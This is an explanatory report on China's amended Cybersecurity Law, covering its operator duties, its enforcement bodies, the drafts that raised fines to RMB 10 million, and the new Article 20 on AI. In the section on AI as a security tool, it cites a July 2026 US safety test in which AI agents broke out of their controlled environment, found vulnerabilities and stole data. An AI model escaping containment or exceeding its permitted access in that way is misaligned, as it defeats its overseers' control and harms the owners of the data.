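# China's Amended Cybersecurity Law: The AI Clause and the New Fines in Force Since January 2026

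## The 2016 law: whom it binds and who enforces it

The Cybersecurity Law is China's main statute on the security of computer networks and the information that passes through them. An amended version took effect on 1 January 2026. The Library of Congress' notice *China* (2026) covers the two changes that drew most of the attention. The law now has its first article on artificial intelligence, and the top fine for security failures rose from RMB 1 million to RMB 10 million (about US$1.43 million).

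Most of the amended law dates from 2016. The NPC Standing Committee, which passes most Chinese laws between the national legislature's annual sessions, adopted the original on 7 November 2016 by 154 votes to none, with one abstention, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025). It had 79 articles and was the country's first comprehensive cybersecurity law, according to China Justice Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of China (2017)*. It took effect on 1 June 2017, and the legislature first amended it in October 2025. AI companies in China had therefore been subject to its duties for years before it mentioned AI.

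### Why a place in a law matters

China had more than 180 cyber-related laws and regulations as of December 2025, according to the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator (Xinhua, *China builds cyber legal framework with over 180 laws, regulations*, 2026). The penalties a company can face under each one depend on who issued it.

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets out how the country's legal rules rank. Laws, which only the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee can pass, rank below the Constitution. Administrative regulations, issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, rank below laws. Departmental rules, issued by ministries and regulators, rank below both. Provinces and cities also make local regulations and rules. A lower norm may not contradict a higher one. The first check on departmental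 rules comes from within the executive, because the State Council can change or annul any it finds inappropriate. Since March 2023 it has also had express authority to review them on its own initiative, as NPC Observer explains in *NPC 2023* (2023).

The ranking limits what a ministry can demand. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a departmental rule may not add to the obligations of citizens or companies, or reduce their rights, without a basis in a law or a State Council instrument. A ministry also may not use its own rule to expand its powers. A regulator that wants to impose a new duty on AI companies therefore needs a basis in one of those higher instruments.

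The power to create penalties follows a similar hierarchy, set out in the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021). A law can create any administrative penalty, and only a law can create detention. An administrative regulation can create the others, within the limits of existing law. A departmental rule can normally only fill in details within the range set by a law or regulation. Where neither exists, a ministry may introduce warnings, public criticism and modest fines. The State Council's *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021), a notice on applying the penalty law, caps those fines at RMB 100,000, or RMB 200,000 where a violation has harmful consequences and involves people's lives and health or financial security. Larger fines need the State Council's approval.

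The law's rank matters for AI because the Generative AI Measures of 2023, the rule aimed most directly at chatbots, are a departmental rule and could not themselves set a fine of several million yuan. A fine that large has to come from a higher-ranking law or regulation, and the Cybersecurity Law is one that regulators can look to.

### Who counts as a network operator

Most of the law's duties fall on "network operators", which Article 76 defines as "owners of networks, network managers, and providers of network services" in the translation by Georgetown's CSET, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). A network is any system of computers or other terminals, with related equipment, that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges and processes information according to certain rules. The definitions were the same in substance in the 2016 text, which Stanford's DigiChina translated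 as *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018). They apply regardless of a company's size or line of business. The law firm Reed Smith, in *Overview of MLPS 2.0* (2019), read the term "network operators" as covering virtually every business that operates in China.

Chatbot providers easily fit the definition of a network operator in Article 76, although the article does not mention chatbots. A provider's servers receive a user's question, run it through a model, keep some record of the exchange and send back an answer. Those servers form a network in the sense of the article, and the company that owns or manages them is a network operator. A start-up with no servers of its own, which passes its customers' questions to another firm's model, still provides a service over a network, so it falls under the third part of the definition. Both firms may well be network operators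 for the same conversation.

A developer that trains models in-house and offers nothing to the public is a harder case. It also owns a network and has to secure it, but the duties that concern users barely apply.

Article 2 applies the law to building, running, maintaining and using networks within mainland China, which excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

### What every operator must do

The amendment renumbered much of the law. The article number of each operator duty described below was two lower in the 2016 text, so today's Article 23 was Article 21.

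The central duty is in Article 23, which requires operators to protect their networks according to the ranked protection system. That system existed before the 2016 law. The 2007 ranked protection measures, *信息安全等级保护管理办法*, sorted information systems into five levels by their importance and how much harm damage to them would cause. CSET's translators summarise the levels in a note to Article 23, and the table below arranges them by who or what would be harmed. Where a row has two entries, either kind of harm is enough.

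| Level | Harm to citizens and organisations | Harm to social order and the public interest | Harm to national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some | None | None |
| 2 | Serious or worse | Some | None |
| 3 | | Serious | Some |
| 4 | | Exceptionally serious | Serious |
| 5 | | | Exceptionally serious |

Under the 2007 measures, operators grade their own systems. A June 2018 draft regulation from the Ministry of Public Security, the national police ministry, kept self-assessment as the first step, followed by confirmation of the proposed level, according to Inside Privacy's *China released core national standards updating mandatory cybersecurity requirements*. National standards published in 2019 added technical detail to the updated scheme, and Reed Smith found few changes in the criteria for choosing a level. Because those criteria are based on consequences, the same language model could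 belong to a low-level system when used as a writing assistant and to a much higher-level one when used in a payment network.

Article 23 also requires an operator to set up internal security procedures and put a named person in charge. The operator must defend its network against viruses, attacks and intrusions, classify its data, back up important data and use measures such as encryption. It must also monitor the network and keep logs of network operation and security incidents for at least six months. The article does not mention the text of users' conversations, so a chatbot provider cannot determine from this article alone how long to keep that text.

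Article 27 requires operators to have an emergency plan for incidents and to deal promptly with weaknesses such as software vulnerabilities. When an incident endangers security, they must immediately activate the plan, take remedial measures and report to the authorities. The article sets no deadline in hours and leaves the details of reporting to lower-ranking rules.

Article 26 requires real-name registration only for internet access, domain names, landline and mobile telephone connections, information publication and instant messaging. A company that offers any of these services must obtain a user's true identity and refuse service to anyone who withholds it. A chatbot with a public feed where users post what they have made appears to count as information publication. The wording is less clear about a chatbot that only answers questions.

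Article 49 obliges operators to manage what their users publish. When they discover information that laws or administrative regulations prohibit, they must stop its transmission, take measures such as deleting it to keep it from spreading, preserve the records and report the matter. The categories prohibited by Article 13 include incitement to separatism or subversion of state power, pornography, false information that disrupts economic or social order, and violations of privacy and intellectual property. Article 52 lets the authorities order removals themselves and have material from abroad blocked.

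Legislators wrote Article 49 in 2016 with websites and social media in mind, and it fits chatbots awkwardly. The user supplies the question, but the provider's system generates the answer, which is not obviously "information published by their users". Article 50 fits better because it bars any individual or organisation from sending electronic information with prohibited content. But no provision of the 2016 law deals directly with a machine that composes text on request, which is one reason regulators later wrote separate rules for generative AI.

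Operators must also give technical support to the police and state security agencies in lawful investigations (Article 30), protect personal information (Articles 42 to 44) and run a complaints channel (Article 51). Providers of network products or services must fix security flaws when they discover them and tell users and the authorities (Article 24).

### Extra duties for critical infrastructure

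The law imposes heavier duties on a smaller group, the operators of critical information infrastructure. Article 33 defines this infrastructure as systems whose damage, failure or loss of data could severely endanger national security, people's livelihoods or the public interest. It lists telecommunications, energy, transport, water, finance, public services and e-government as examples and leaves the exact scope to the State Council. Operators outside the group may join the protection scheme voluntarily.

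Those inside it must have a dedicated security body, check the backgrounds of people in key posts, train staff, keep disaster backups of important systems and hold regular emergency drills. They must test their networks for risks at least once a year and send the results to the department responsible for them. Two further duties reach well beyond the operator's own security staff:

- Under Article 39, personal information and important data that the operator collects or generates in mainland China must stay in mainland China. If business needs truly require a transfer abroad, the operator must first go through a security assessment.
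- Under Article 37, a purchase of network products or services that may affect national security must go through a national security review, which the Cyberspace Administration organises with other departments.

The purchasing rule can affect AI companies that do not operate critical infrastructure. When a power company or a large bank buys an AI service, the buyer has the duty to undergo review, but the seller can lose the contract.

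### Who enforces the law

China divides cybersecurity regulation among several authorities. Article 9 makes the Cyberspace Administration responsible for overall coordination and some direct supervision. The State Council's telecommunications department (the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology), the police and "other relevant agencies" supervise within their own fields, and local governments from the county level up also have supervisory duties. Most of the penalty articles refer only to the "relevant main oversight departments", so which authority imposes a fine depends on the duty breached.

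In practice, which authority enforces the law depends largely on the subject matter. The police supervise and inspect ranked protection, as they already did under the 2007 measures, while the secrecy and cryptography authorities oversee their own parts of it. Only the police can detain people under the law, for up to 15 days, for acts such as breaking into networks or supplying the tools to do so. The Cyberspace Administration leads security reviews of purchases and assessments of data transfers, and shares supervision of online content with other departments. Sector regulators supervise their own industries, an arrangement that also appears in a policy text on ranked protection that DigiChina translated.

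If officials at provincial level or above find a significant security risk in a network or learn of an incident, Article 58 allows them to start with an interview rather than a penalty. They can call in the operator's legal representative or the person in charge, and the operator must then correct the problem as they direct.

The authorities' powers are still likely to overlap. If a chatbot leaks user data, the police might act because the provider neglected its ranked protection duties, and the Cyberspace Administration might act because personal information got out. Under the National People's Congress' penalty law, the authority that opens a case first keeps it. If two authorities cannot settle a disagreement over a case, it goes to their common superior. Under the State Council's notice, the justice departments mediate when the two belong to different hierarchies. The penalty law also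 allows only one fine per company for the same violation. Where several provisions would each impose a fine, the heaviest applies.

### The fines before 2026

The penalties for neglecting any of these duties were low. Old Article 59 covered the ranked protection duties and the duties on incidents. An ordinary operator that breached them first received a warning and an order to correct the failure. It was fined only if it refused or if the failure had already led to harm. The fine was RMB 10,000 to RMB 100,000 (about US$14,300) for the operator and RMB 5,000 to RMB 50,000 for the managers directly responsible. For critical infrastructure operators, the range was RMB 100,000 to RMB 1 million, with RMB 10,000 to RMB 100,000 for managers.

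These fines were fixed sums with no link to turnover, so the country's largest internet company and a small web shop faced the same maximum. Under old Article 68, an operator that failed to remove prohibited information could be fined up to RMB 500,000, five times the maximum for an ordinary operator's security failure under old Article 59. The authorities could also suspend its business or close its website, which Article 59 did not allow.

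The RMB 100,000 ceiling also looks odd for a law, which ranks above departmental rules. Since 2021, a State Council notice has let ministries set fines of up to that amount by departmental rule in fields where no law exists. The notice also bars ministries from exceeding the fine that a law sets for a similar violation, so a low figure in the Cybersecurity Law could hold down fines in the rules beneath it as well.

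In 2021 the Standing Committee added two laws that overlap with this one. The Data Security Law governs how organisations handle and protect all kinds of data, especially data that matters for national security. The Personal Information Protection Law is China's general privacy statute and sets much higher fines.

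## The drafts of 2022 to September 2025: how large the fines should be

By the end of 2021 China had three national laws on data and networks, and the oldest, the Cybersecurity Law, carried by far the lowest fines. Mayer Brown's *China Proposes Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law* (2025) compares the maximum fines for companies: RMB 1 million under the Cybersecurity Law, RMB 10 million under the Data Security Law for violations with serious consequences, and RMB 50 million (about US$7 million) or 5% of annual revenue under the Personal Information Protection Law. The Cyberspace Administration enforces all three laws.

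The size of a penalty could therefore depend on whether an attacker stole personal data. For example, if hackers stole customers' details from a ticket seller that had neglected basic network security, the seller could be fined up to RMB 50 million or 5% of revenue under the privacy law. If they only knocked its site offline, the maximum fine for the same neglect was RMB 100,000, the cap in old Article 59 for companies that did not run critical infrastructure.

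Fan and Zhou write in *China's Cybersecurity Law Amendments* that the old law was often criticized because its low fines let some businesses take security risks without substantial consequences. Bird & Bird's *Key Revisions and Compliance Recommendations of the PRC Cybersecurity Law* also finds the old penalties too light and the law a poor fit with the two newer ones. The legislature had also amended the Administrative Penalty Law in 2021, and China Justice Observer (2022) says the first draft amendment aimed to make all these laws consistent.

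### September 2022: up to 5% of turnover

The Cyberspace Administration released that draft in September 2022. NPC Observer and Linklaters' *China proposes to amend the Cybersecurity Law* give the date as 12 September, while several other accounts give 14 September. The public had until 29 September to comment.

The draft did include a fine based on turnover, according to a summary of the proposed penalties by Duan, Cai and Jin, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun. An operator that neglected its security duties would still first receive a warning and an order to correct the failure. If it refused, or if the violation was severe, it could be fined up to RMB 1 million, ten times the old maximum for an ordinary operator. In "particularly serious circumstances", authorities at provincial level or above could fine it RMB 1 million to RMB 50 million, or up to 5% of the previous year's turnover.

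In those cases, the authorities could fine the managers and staff directly responsible RMB 100,000 to RMB 1 million each. They could also bar these people from serving as directors, supervisors or senior executives, or from holding key posts in cybersecurity and network operation.

At a turnover of RMB 1 billion, 5% equals the fixed sum of RMB 50 million. For any company with a higher turnover, the percentage allowed a larger fine than the fixed sum did. A company with a turnover of RMB 100 billion could in theory have been fined RMB 5 billion.

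The same maximum applied to operators that failed to remove prohibited content, up from RMB 500,000. Critical infrastructure operators that used products without the required national security review already faced a fine of one to ten times the purchase price, and the draft added an alternative fine of up to 5% of turnover. For violations of personal information rights, the drafters replaced the Cybersecurity Law's own penalties with a reference to other laws, chiefly the privacy law. They did the same for infrastructure operators that broke the rules on storing data in China and sending it abroad. Duan and colleagues note that the new maximums for both companies and individuals followed those of the privacy law.

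Supporters of the draft based their case mainly on the size of China's internet companies. Cao (2022), in *Cybersecurity law violators to face heavier penalties*, quotes Zuo Xiaodong, a professor at the University of Science and Technology of China, who said the existing law imposed similar fines on internet giants and small online firms and so did not effectively deter the giants. Zuo also defended the job bans, saying companies often neglected security because their employers had little awareness of it. Wang Sixin, a law professor at Communication University of China, noted that the European Union already used revenue-related fines.

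SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards and regulation, agreed that the old penalties did not intimidate large internet companies, but it doubted that authorities could apply the new ones fairly. The amount of a fine depended entirely on how serious officials judged the circumstances to be. The draft also had no principle of "no penalty for compliance", so a company that had met all its duties could still face a fine after an unexpected incident. A company might also name someone as responsible for security without giving that person real authority, and the personal penalty could then fall on the wrong individual.

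SESEC also wanted the final text to say whether "turnover" meant sales in China or worldwide. For a foreign company with sales of RMB 2 billion in China and RMB 100 billion worldwide, the maximum fine would be RMB 100 million if only sales in China counted and RMB 5 billion if worldwide sales did.

### March 2025: a fixed maximum of RMB 10 million

The 2022 draft never became law. Fan and Zhou recount that the Cyberspace Administration kept working on other data rules, including the Regulations on Network Data Security Management, which took effect on 1 January 2025. The NPC Standing Committee meanwhile put the amendment on its legislative plans for 2024 and 2025. On 28 March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration published a second draft and took comments until 27 April.

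The turnover-based fine had disappeared. The highest fine for a company was now RMB 10 million, a fifth of the fixed sum in the 2022 draft, while the highest fine for an individual stayed at RMB 1 million. Meng, in *Revised CSL Draft*, sets out a scale for security failures that rises mostly with the harm done:

- For a first violation, an ordinary operator could receive a fine of RMB 10,000 to RMB 50,000 along with the warning. Under both the 2016 law and the 2022 draft, a minor first violation brought only a warning and an order to correct it. Critical infrastructure operators faced RMB 50,000 to RMB 100,000.
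- If the operator refused to correct the failure, or if the failure led to a security incident, the range was RMB 50,000 to RMB 500,000. For critical infrastructure it was RMB 100,000 to RMB 1 million, as in the 2016 law.
- A massive data leak, or the partial loss of a critical infrastructure system's functions, would bring a fine of RMB 500,000 to RMB 2 million.
- The loss of such a system's main functions would bring a fine of RMB 2 million to RMB 10 million.

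This scale gave officials more guidance than the 2022 phrase "particularly serious circumstances". It also made most companies unlikely to face the top fine. An ordinary business that leaked a very large amount of data would normally fall in the third band, where the maximum fine was RMB 2 million. The top band was for consequences as grave as a power or telecommunications system losing its main functions.

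The rules on prohibited content were not tied to infrastructure in this way. Fan and Zhou list three bands for operators that failed to deal with illegal information: RMB 50,000 to RMB 500,000, up to RMB 2 million in severe cases, and up to RMB 10 million in particularly severe ones. A social media company could therefore reach the maximum more easily by leaving prohibited posts online than by neglecting its security.

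The other turnover-based fine, for unreviewed purchases by critical infrastructure operators, was also gone. According to Mayer Brown, the maximum fine for such purchases stayed at the existing law's ten times the purchase price. For individuals, Meng's list of penalties includes only fines, not the job bans of 2022.

SESEC's *China Seeks Public Opinions on the Second Amendment to Cybersecurity Law* explains that the March draft would also apply the higher fines for serious consequences to some other violations, such as putting malicious programs in network products. The draft added a new article penalising the sale of critical network equipment and specialised security products that lacked the required certification or testing. The 2016 law required these checks but set no penalty for sellers who skipped them. Mayer Brown gives the proposed fine as one to three times the illegal gain, or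 up to RMB 100,000 if there was none.

None of these commentaries cites an official reason for dropping the turnover-based fine. Most likely, the drafters stopped modelling the fines on the privacy law and began modelling them on the Data Security Law. The 2022 maximum matched the privacy law's, whereas Mayer Brown describes the RMB 10 million limit as bringing the Cybersecurity Law closer to the Data Security Law. SESEC's later account of the September draft, *China Revises Cybersecurity Law to Strengthen Legal Liability*, also describes the higher fines for serious security failures as in line with the Data Security Law.

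That choice has some logic. The March draft still referred personal information cases to the privacy law, so authorities could use the 5% fine when a company violated its customers' privacy, but not for a failure that involved no personal information, such as an outage. In those cases, Zuo's complaint about the old law would still partly hold. For a company with a turnover of RMB 100 billion, a fine of RMB 10 million is 0.01% of a year's sales. The accompanying powers to suspend its business, close its apps or revoke its licences were a more serious threat to a company of that size.

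The March draft also addressed some of the criticism that the 2022 version was too harsh. A new article would let authorities reduce or waive penalties when an operator limited the harm it had caused, or promptly corrected a minor first violation. SESEC found the wording too vague to rely on, because the article did not define minor violations or minor harm, or specify which authority would decide.

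### September 2025: the first reading

The amendment reached the NPC Standing Committee on 8 September 2025 for a first reading at a session that ended on 12 September. *High penalties suggested for data breaches* (Jiang, 2025) reports maximum fines of RMB 10 million for companies and RMB 1 million for individuals, the same as in the March draft. According to MLex's *China's top legislature issues draft cybersecurity law amendment for public comment* (2025), the text mirrors the regulator's draft.

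| Highest fine | 2016 law | September 2022 draft | March 2025 draft | September 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, security failure | RMB 1 million | RMB 50 million or 5% of turnover | RMB 10 million | RMB 10 million |
| Company, failure to remove prohibited content | RMB 500,000 | RMB 50 million or 5% of turnover | RMB 10 million | RMB 10 million |
| Individual responsible for either failure | RMB 100,000 | RMB 1 million | RMB 1 million | RMB 1 million |

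Wang Ruihe, deputy director of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, said higher penalties were needed because network intrusions, cyberattacks and the spread of illegal information had become frequent, and because the law needed to fit better with related legislation. In the remarks Jiang reports, Wang did not mention the gap between large and small companies, which had been Zuo's main argument for the 2022 proposal. Xinhua's *China mulls amendment to cybersecurity law to strengthen legal responsibilities* (2025) lists the laws the draft had to match as the Data Security Law, the privacy law and the Administrative Penalty Law.

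The leniency article stayed in the draft when it moved to the legislature. According to Jiang, an operator could also seek a lighter penalty by showing that it was not at fault. This partly provided the protection for compliant companies that SESEC had found missing in 2022, although the operator would need evidence.

SESEC reports that the drafters drew on recent enforcement for the provisions on prohibited content. The draft covered operators that discovered illegal information and did nothing, and those that ignored an official instruction to deal with it.

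A third round of public comment ran from 12 September to 11 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National People’s Congress opened public consultation on Cybersecurity Law (Draft Amendment)*. The Legislative Affairs Commission also sent the draft to provincial legislatures, central departments, some national deputies and research institutions, according to a legislative committee's report that Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* reproduces in English.

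### Amending by "small incision"

Through all three drafts, the duties of network operators stayed largely as they were in 2016. Huanqiu's *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025) reports that Wang Xiang, the Legislative Affairs Commission's spokesperson, told a press conference on 23 October 2025 that lawmakers were changing the liability system by "small incision" (小切口), which China Policy translates as a "piecemeal approach". The legislature passes a decision that lists changes to selected articles instead of rewriting the whole law. The other articles keep their wording, though their numbers may change. The decision adopted that October contained 14 items.

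Companies could therefore face much larger fines for breaking rules they already knew. The requirements to follow the ranked protection system, keep logs and respond to incidents did not change. The method also left older gaps open, such as the poor fit between chatbots and the duty to manage what users publish.

Neither of the 2025 drafts contained an article on AI. SESEC's article-by-article account of the March draft places the changes in the chapter on legal liability and lists none on AI. SESEC nevertheless connected the September draft with China's national AI strategy, and Bird & Bird, writing after the law took effect, list the old law's failure to address AI risks among the shortcomings that led to the amendment. But the drafts give little evidence that AI was an original motive. The committee report of 24 October 2025, translated by Geopolitechs, recommends adding an AI article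 in response to comments on the September draft.

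## October 2025: how the AI clause was added and what it says

The draft amendment did not mention AI at its first reading. About seven weeks later, the NPC Standing Committee adopted the AI clause as the new Article 20.

### From public comments to the final vote

The Constitution and Law Committee, which revises bills for the legislature between readings, attributed the idea of an AI article to some members of the Standing Committee, local authorities and members of the public in its report of 24 October. According to Geopolitechs' translation, they wanted the law to respond to the rapid spread of AI by supporting innovation, strengthening infrastructure and preventing risks. The report does not name them or give their numbers. Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) reports 162 public comments after the first reading, but these were on the whole bill.

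The committee went through the draft article by article on 28 September, with officials from the Cyberspace Administration present. The public comment period closed on 11 October, and the committee met again on 15 October.

On 23 October Wang Xiang, the spokesperson for the Legislative Affairs Commission, announced the new article. Huanqiu quotes Wang as calling it a "principle-based provision" (原则性规定) on AI safety and development and describing AI as a strategic technology behind a new wave of technological and industrial change. China Daily's *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight* (2025) reports that Wang also said technologies such as AI had created new challenges for cybersecurity and that cybercrimes were frequent. The provision was meant to help balance technological development with security.

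The second reading began the next day. The committee's report recommended three sets of changes besides the AI clause. A new Article 3 puts cybersecurity work under the leadership of the Communist Party and calls for planning development and security together. A new paragraph in Article 42 requires network operators to follow the Civil Code and the privacy law when they handle personal information. The remaining changes concerned penalties.

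Standing Committee member Hao Ping wanted a legislative framework to ensure that AI complies with security standards, according to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025). Hao also asked for early assessment and constant monitoring of AI applications to make them compliant, transparent and accountable. The adopted clause mentions monitoring and assessment but not compliance, transparency or accountability.

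The Standing Committee adopted the amendment on 28 October, the last day of its session. NPC Observer gives no vote count. The 2016 law had three readings over more than a year, whereas the amendment had two. Wang announced the AI clause only five days before its adoption, and the legislature held no further public consultation in between, so people could ask for an article on AI but had no formal opportunity to comment on its wording.

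Xinhua reports that the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted its recommendations for the next five-year plan the week before the vote on the amendment, and that they became public on the day of the vote. The recommendations call on China to refine its AI laws, policies, application standards and ethical codes. The Constitution and Law Committee's report says in general terms that the amendment carries out Central Committee decisions, but for the AI clause it cites only the comments the committee had received.

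### How the wording changed in five days

Wang summarised the article on 23 October. The committee's report gave a fuller wording on 24 October, and the Standing Committee adopted a slightly different version on 28 October.

| Subject | Wang's summary, 23 October | Committee report, 24 October | Adopted text, 28 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Support basic theory and key technologies such as algorithms | Same | Same |
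| Infrastructure | Advance AI infrastructure | Names training data and computing power | Names training data and computing power |
| Ethics | Improve AI ethical norms | Same | Same |
| Risk | Strengthen monitoring and assessment of security risks | Same | Strengthen monitoring and assessment of risks |
| Supervision | Innovate and strengthen AI security supervision | Same | Strengthen security supervision |
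| Aim | Promote the healthy development of AI | Same | Promote the application and healthy development of AI |
| AI as a security tool | No mention | No mention | Separate second paragraph |

The difference over infrastructure probably means little, since Wang was giving only the main points. The wording on monitoring changed later, from "security risks" in the committee's version to "risks" in the final text. The new wording seems broader, because it could cover problems such as discrimination or job losses that few people would call security risks. But the drafters also merged two phrases into one, and they may just have wanted to avoid repeating a word.

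The clause no longer includes the call to "innovate" in supervising AI, which had hinted that regulators should develop new methods for AI as well as apply existing ones more strictly. Its aim now includes the word "application", so the clause explicitly promotes using AI as well as developing it.

The committee's report of 24 October gives a reason for having an AI article but not for these changes, which were made later. NPC Observer lists another committee report, dated 27 October, on suggestions for revision. After the vote, a Legislative Affairs Commission official explained the clause only in general terms, saying in a written reply to reporters that the AI provisions "actively responded to" practical needs in AI governance and development, according to China Daily's *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision* (2025).

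### The first paragraph, phrase by phrase

Article 20 assigns every task to "the state", names no agency, and sets no budget or deadline. Who will carry out each task therefore depends on how the government already divides its work. Neighbouring articles are more specific. Article 16 makes the State Council's standardisation department and other departments responsible for cybersecurity standards, Article 17 requires the State Council and provincial governments to increase investment, and Article 21 requires governments at all levels to organise public education.

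The opening phrase promises support for research on the theoretical foundations of AI and for work on "key technologies such as algorithms". Providing that support falls mainly to the science ministry, the public research funds and local governments. The State Council had already made both kinds of research national priorities in its 2017 plan for developing a new generation of AI. Linklaters' *China's 2025 Cybersecurity Law Amendments* also finds that the clause's language on research, data and computing echoes existing policies. AI research is a new subject for this law, though. Article 17 supports research on cybersecurity technology, while Article 20 covers AI research even when it is unrelated to cybersecurity.

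The clause next covers "infrastructure such as training data resources and computing power". Training data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns. Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) mistranslates the Chinese term for training data resources, 训练数据资源, as "the training of data resources". The clause treats training data, like data centres, as infrastructure that the state helps to build. China has been developing a national network of data-centre hubs since 2022 under its "East Data, West Computing" programme. The National Data Administration, founded in 2023, works to make more data available, and Article 19 of the law already promoted the opening of public data.

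Article 20 does not specify which data developers may use, so it neither permits nor prohibits training a model on copyrighted books or users' conversations. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for rules on the lawful use of training data, and on who owns data and shares the income from it, in *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法* (2026), an interview first published in the newspaper *Legal Daily*. Zhi said that rules were scarcest in this area and that their absence here held the industry back most. The interview appeared in July 2026, six months after the clause took effect.

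The clause says the state "improves" ethical norms, which implies that some already exist. An expert committee that advises the government on AI published ethical norms in 2021. In 2023 the science ministry and other departments issued trial measures requiring institutions that do ethically sensitive AI research to set up ethics review committees. The Chinese word for norms, 规范, can refer to voluntary principles or binding rules, and Article 20 does not specify which the state should develop.

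The phrase in Article 20 on strengthening "risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision" is the most relevant to regulators. The authorities that already share cybersecurity supervision under Article 9 will probably carry out this work too. The law already had a system for monitoring risks and issuing warnings, now in Articles 53 to 57, but that system deals with cybersecurity incidents such as attacks and intrusions, while the phrase in Article 20 is not limited to them.

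Departmental rules already required certain AI providers to undergo security assessments and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. In September 2025, while the bill was before the legislature, China's national cybersecurity standards committee released a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding guide to AI risks and how to manage them.

The paragraph ends with the aim of promoting the "application and healthy development of AI". "Healthy development" is a stock phrase in Chinese legislation, and Article 1 uses it for the digitalisation of the economy and society. The late addition of "application" fits the State Council's "AI Plus" initiative, launched in August 2025 to spread AI through industry, research, consumer services and government. The committee documents do not mention the initiative, so the connection is only a plausible guess.

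### The second paragraph: AI as a security tool

The second paragraph of Article 20 supports new approaches to managing cybersecurity and the use of AI and other new technologies to protect networks. Most of it dates from 2016. Under the second paragraph of old Article 18, the state supported "innovative methods of cybersecurity management" and the use of new network technologies, in the wording of DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). The amendment moved this content to Article 20 and replaced "new network technologies" with "AI and other new technologies".

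The likely users of these tools are security companies, network operators and the authorities. An operator might, for instance, use a model to search its logs for signs of an intrusion. Article 23 already requires operators to monitor their networks and guard against attacks, but lets them choose their tools. The new paragraph does not require anyone to use AI, and it does not relax the rules on personal information for a company that feeds users' data into a security model.

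Recent attacks have strengthened the case for this kind of defence. In *全民合力守护智能时代网络安全*, Xie Yongjiang (2026) argues that AI has made attacks cheaper and more automated, and that defences that rely on fixed rules and known signatures will struggle against AI agents, programs that act on their own to reach a goal. Xie cites a July 2026 safety test in the United States in which agents broke out of their controlled environment, found vulnerabilities and stole data.

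### Safety, security and the word *anquan*

English-language reports differ on whether Article 20 concerns AI safety or AI security, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both. CSET translates the phrase on supervision as "security supervision", and Xinhua as "safety supervision". Xinhua's report on the second reading used both words in one sentence, with "security" for risk monitoring and "safety" for regulation. *Anquan* also appears in the Chinese names of the Cybersecurity Law and the Work Safety Law, the statute on industrial accidents, which Article 59 mentions.

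English-speaking specialists often distinguish AI security from AI safety. AI security usually means protecting a system from attackers, such as someone who steals a model or tampers with its training data. AI safety usually means preventing the system itself from doing harm, including when nobody has attacked it. A chatbot that gives a patient dangerous medical advice has a safety problem, even if its servers are secure.

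Article 76 defines "cybersecurity" (网络安全) as the ability to keep networks running reliably and to protect the integrity, secrecy and availability of their data, which is close to the English "security". Article 20 refers to *anquan* supervision without the word for "network", and the law does not define *anquan* on its own, so Article 76 does not settle what the term means there.

The wording of Article 20 better supports a broad reading of "security supervision", because the phrase appears in a paragraph about AI in general, next to ethical norms. Chinese commentators also use the Chinese word for "security" broadly. Xie's list of AI risks includes data poisoning and model theft, which are security problems in the English sense, alongside deepfakes and low-quality AI-generated content. A narrow reading would apply the Article 76 definition to Article 20, since both are in a cybersecurity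 law. The translation "security supervision" is accurate as long as readers do not take it to exclude safety.

### No duty for companies and no penalty

Chinese laws normally mark a legal duty with the word *yingdang* (应当), or "shall". The word appears in Article 23, which requires network operators to protect their systems, but not in Article 20, the AI clause. Geopolitechs' translation of Article 20 has "the state shall support", which sounds more like a command than the Chinese does. CSET's "the state supports" is closer.

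The clause sits in Chapter II of the law, on the "support and promotion of cybersecurity", and does not mention companies, developers or network operators. The operators' main duties begin in Chapter III.

Most articles in the penalty chapter list the provisions they enforce, and none cites Article 20 or any other article in Chapter II. Article 61, for example, punishes breaches of Articles 23 and 27 and of four articles on critical infrastructure. Other articles penalize malicious programs, missing real-name checks, hacking, unreviewed purchases and prohibited content.

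A few provisions apply to violations of the law in general. Article 70 puts violations on public credit records, and Article 75 makes violators liable for the harm they cause to others. Neither helps to enforce the AI clause, Article 20, because that clause imposes no duties on companies. An AI developer with no ethics policy and no system for assessing risks does not violate Article 20, though it may well be breaking other rules.

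### How much legal force the clause has

Lawyers and scholars agree on what the clause contains but differ on how much it matters. Some consider Article 20 a declaratory provision that changes little. Others think it writes the government's earlier practice on AI into statute and gives regulators a legal basis for further rules.

The clause's wording and its official description are both good evidence for the declaratory view. Wang called the clause principle-based before the vote, and the later changes added no detail. Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* finds that the amendment signals strategic intent without detailed policy proposals or mechanisms to carry them out. The legislature also took the clause's second paragraph, with only a few words changed, from a provision that had been in force for more than eight years without imposing a duty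 on any company.

The authorities could also act against some AI products without the clause, under the ordinary rules on personal information. Jin Xin's *新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (2026), an article in the *People's Daily*, describes a case against a Beijing company whose app let users upload pictures for AI avatars. The app demanded storage access it did not need for this, and it collected information in the background about which other apps users installed and removed. The Cyberspace Administration's officials found that the company had collected more personal information than necessary, in violation of the Cybersecurity Law and the privacy law. They ordered corrections, issued a warning and imposed a fine.

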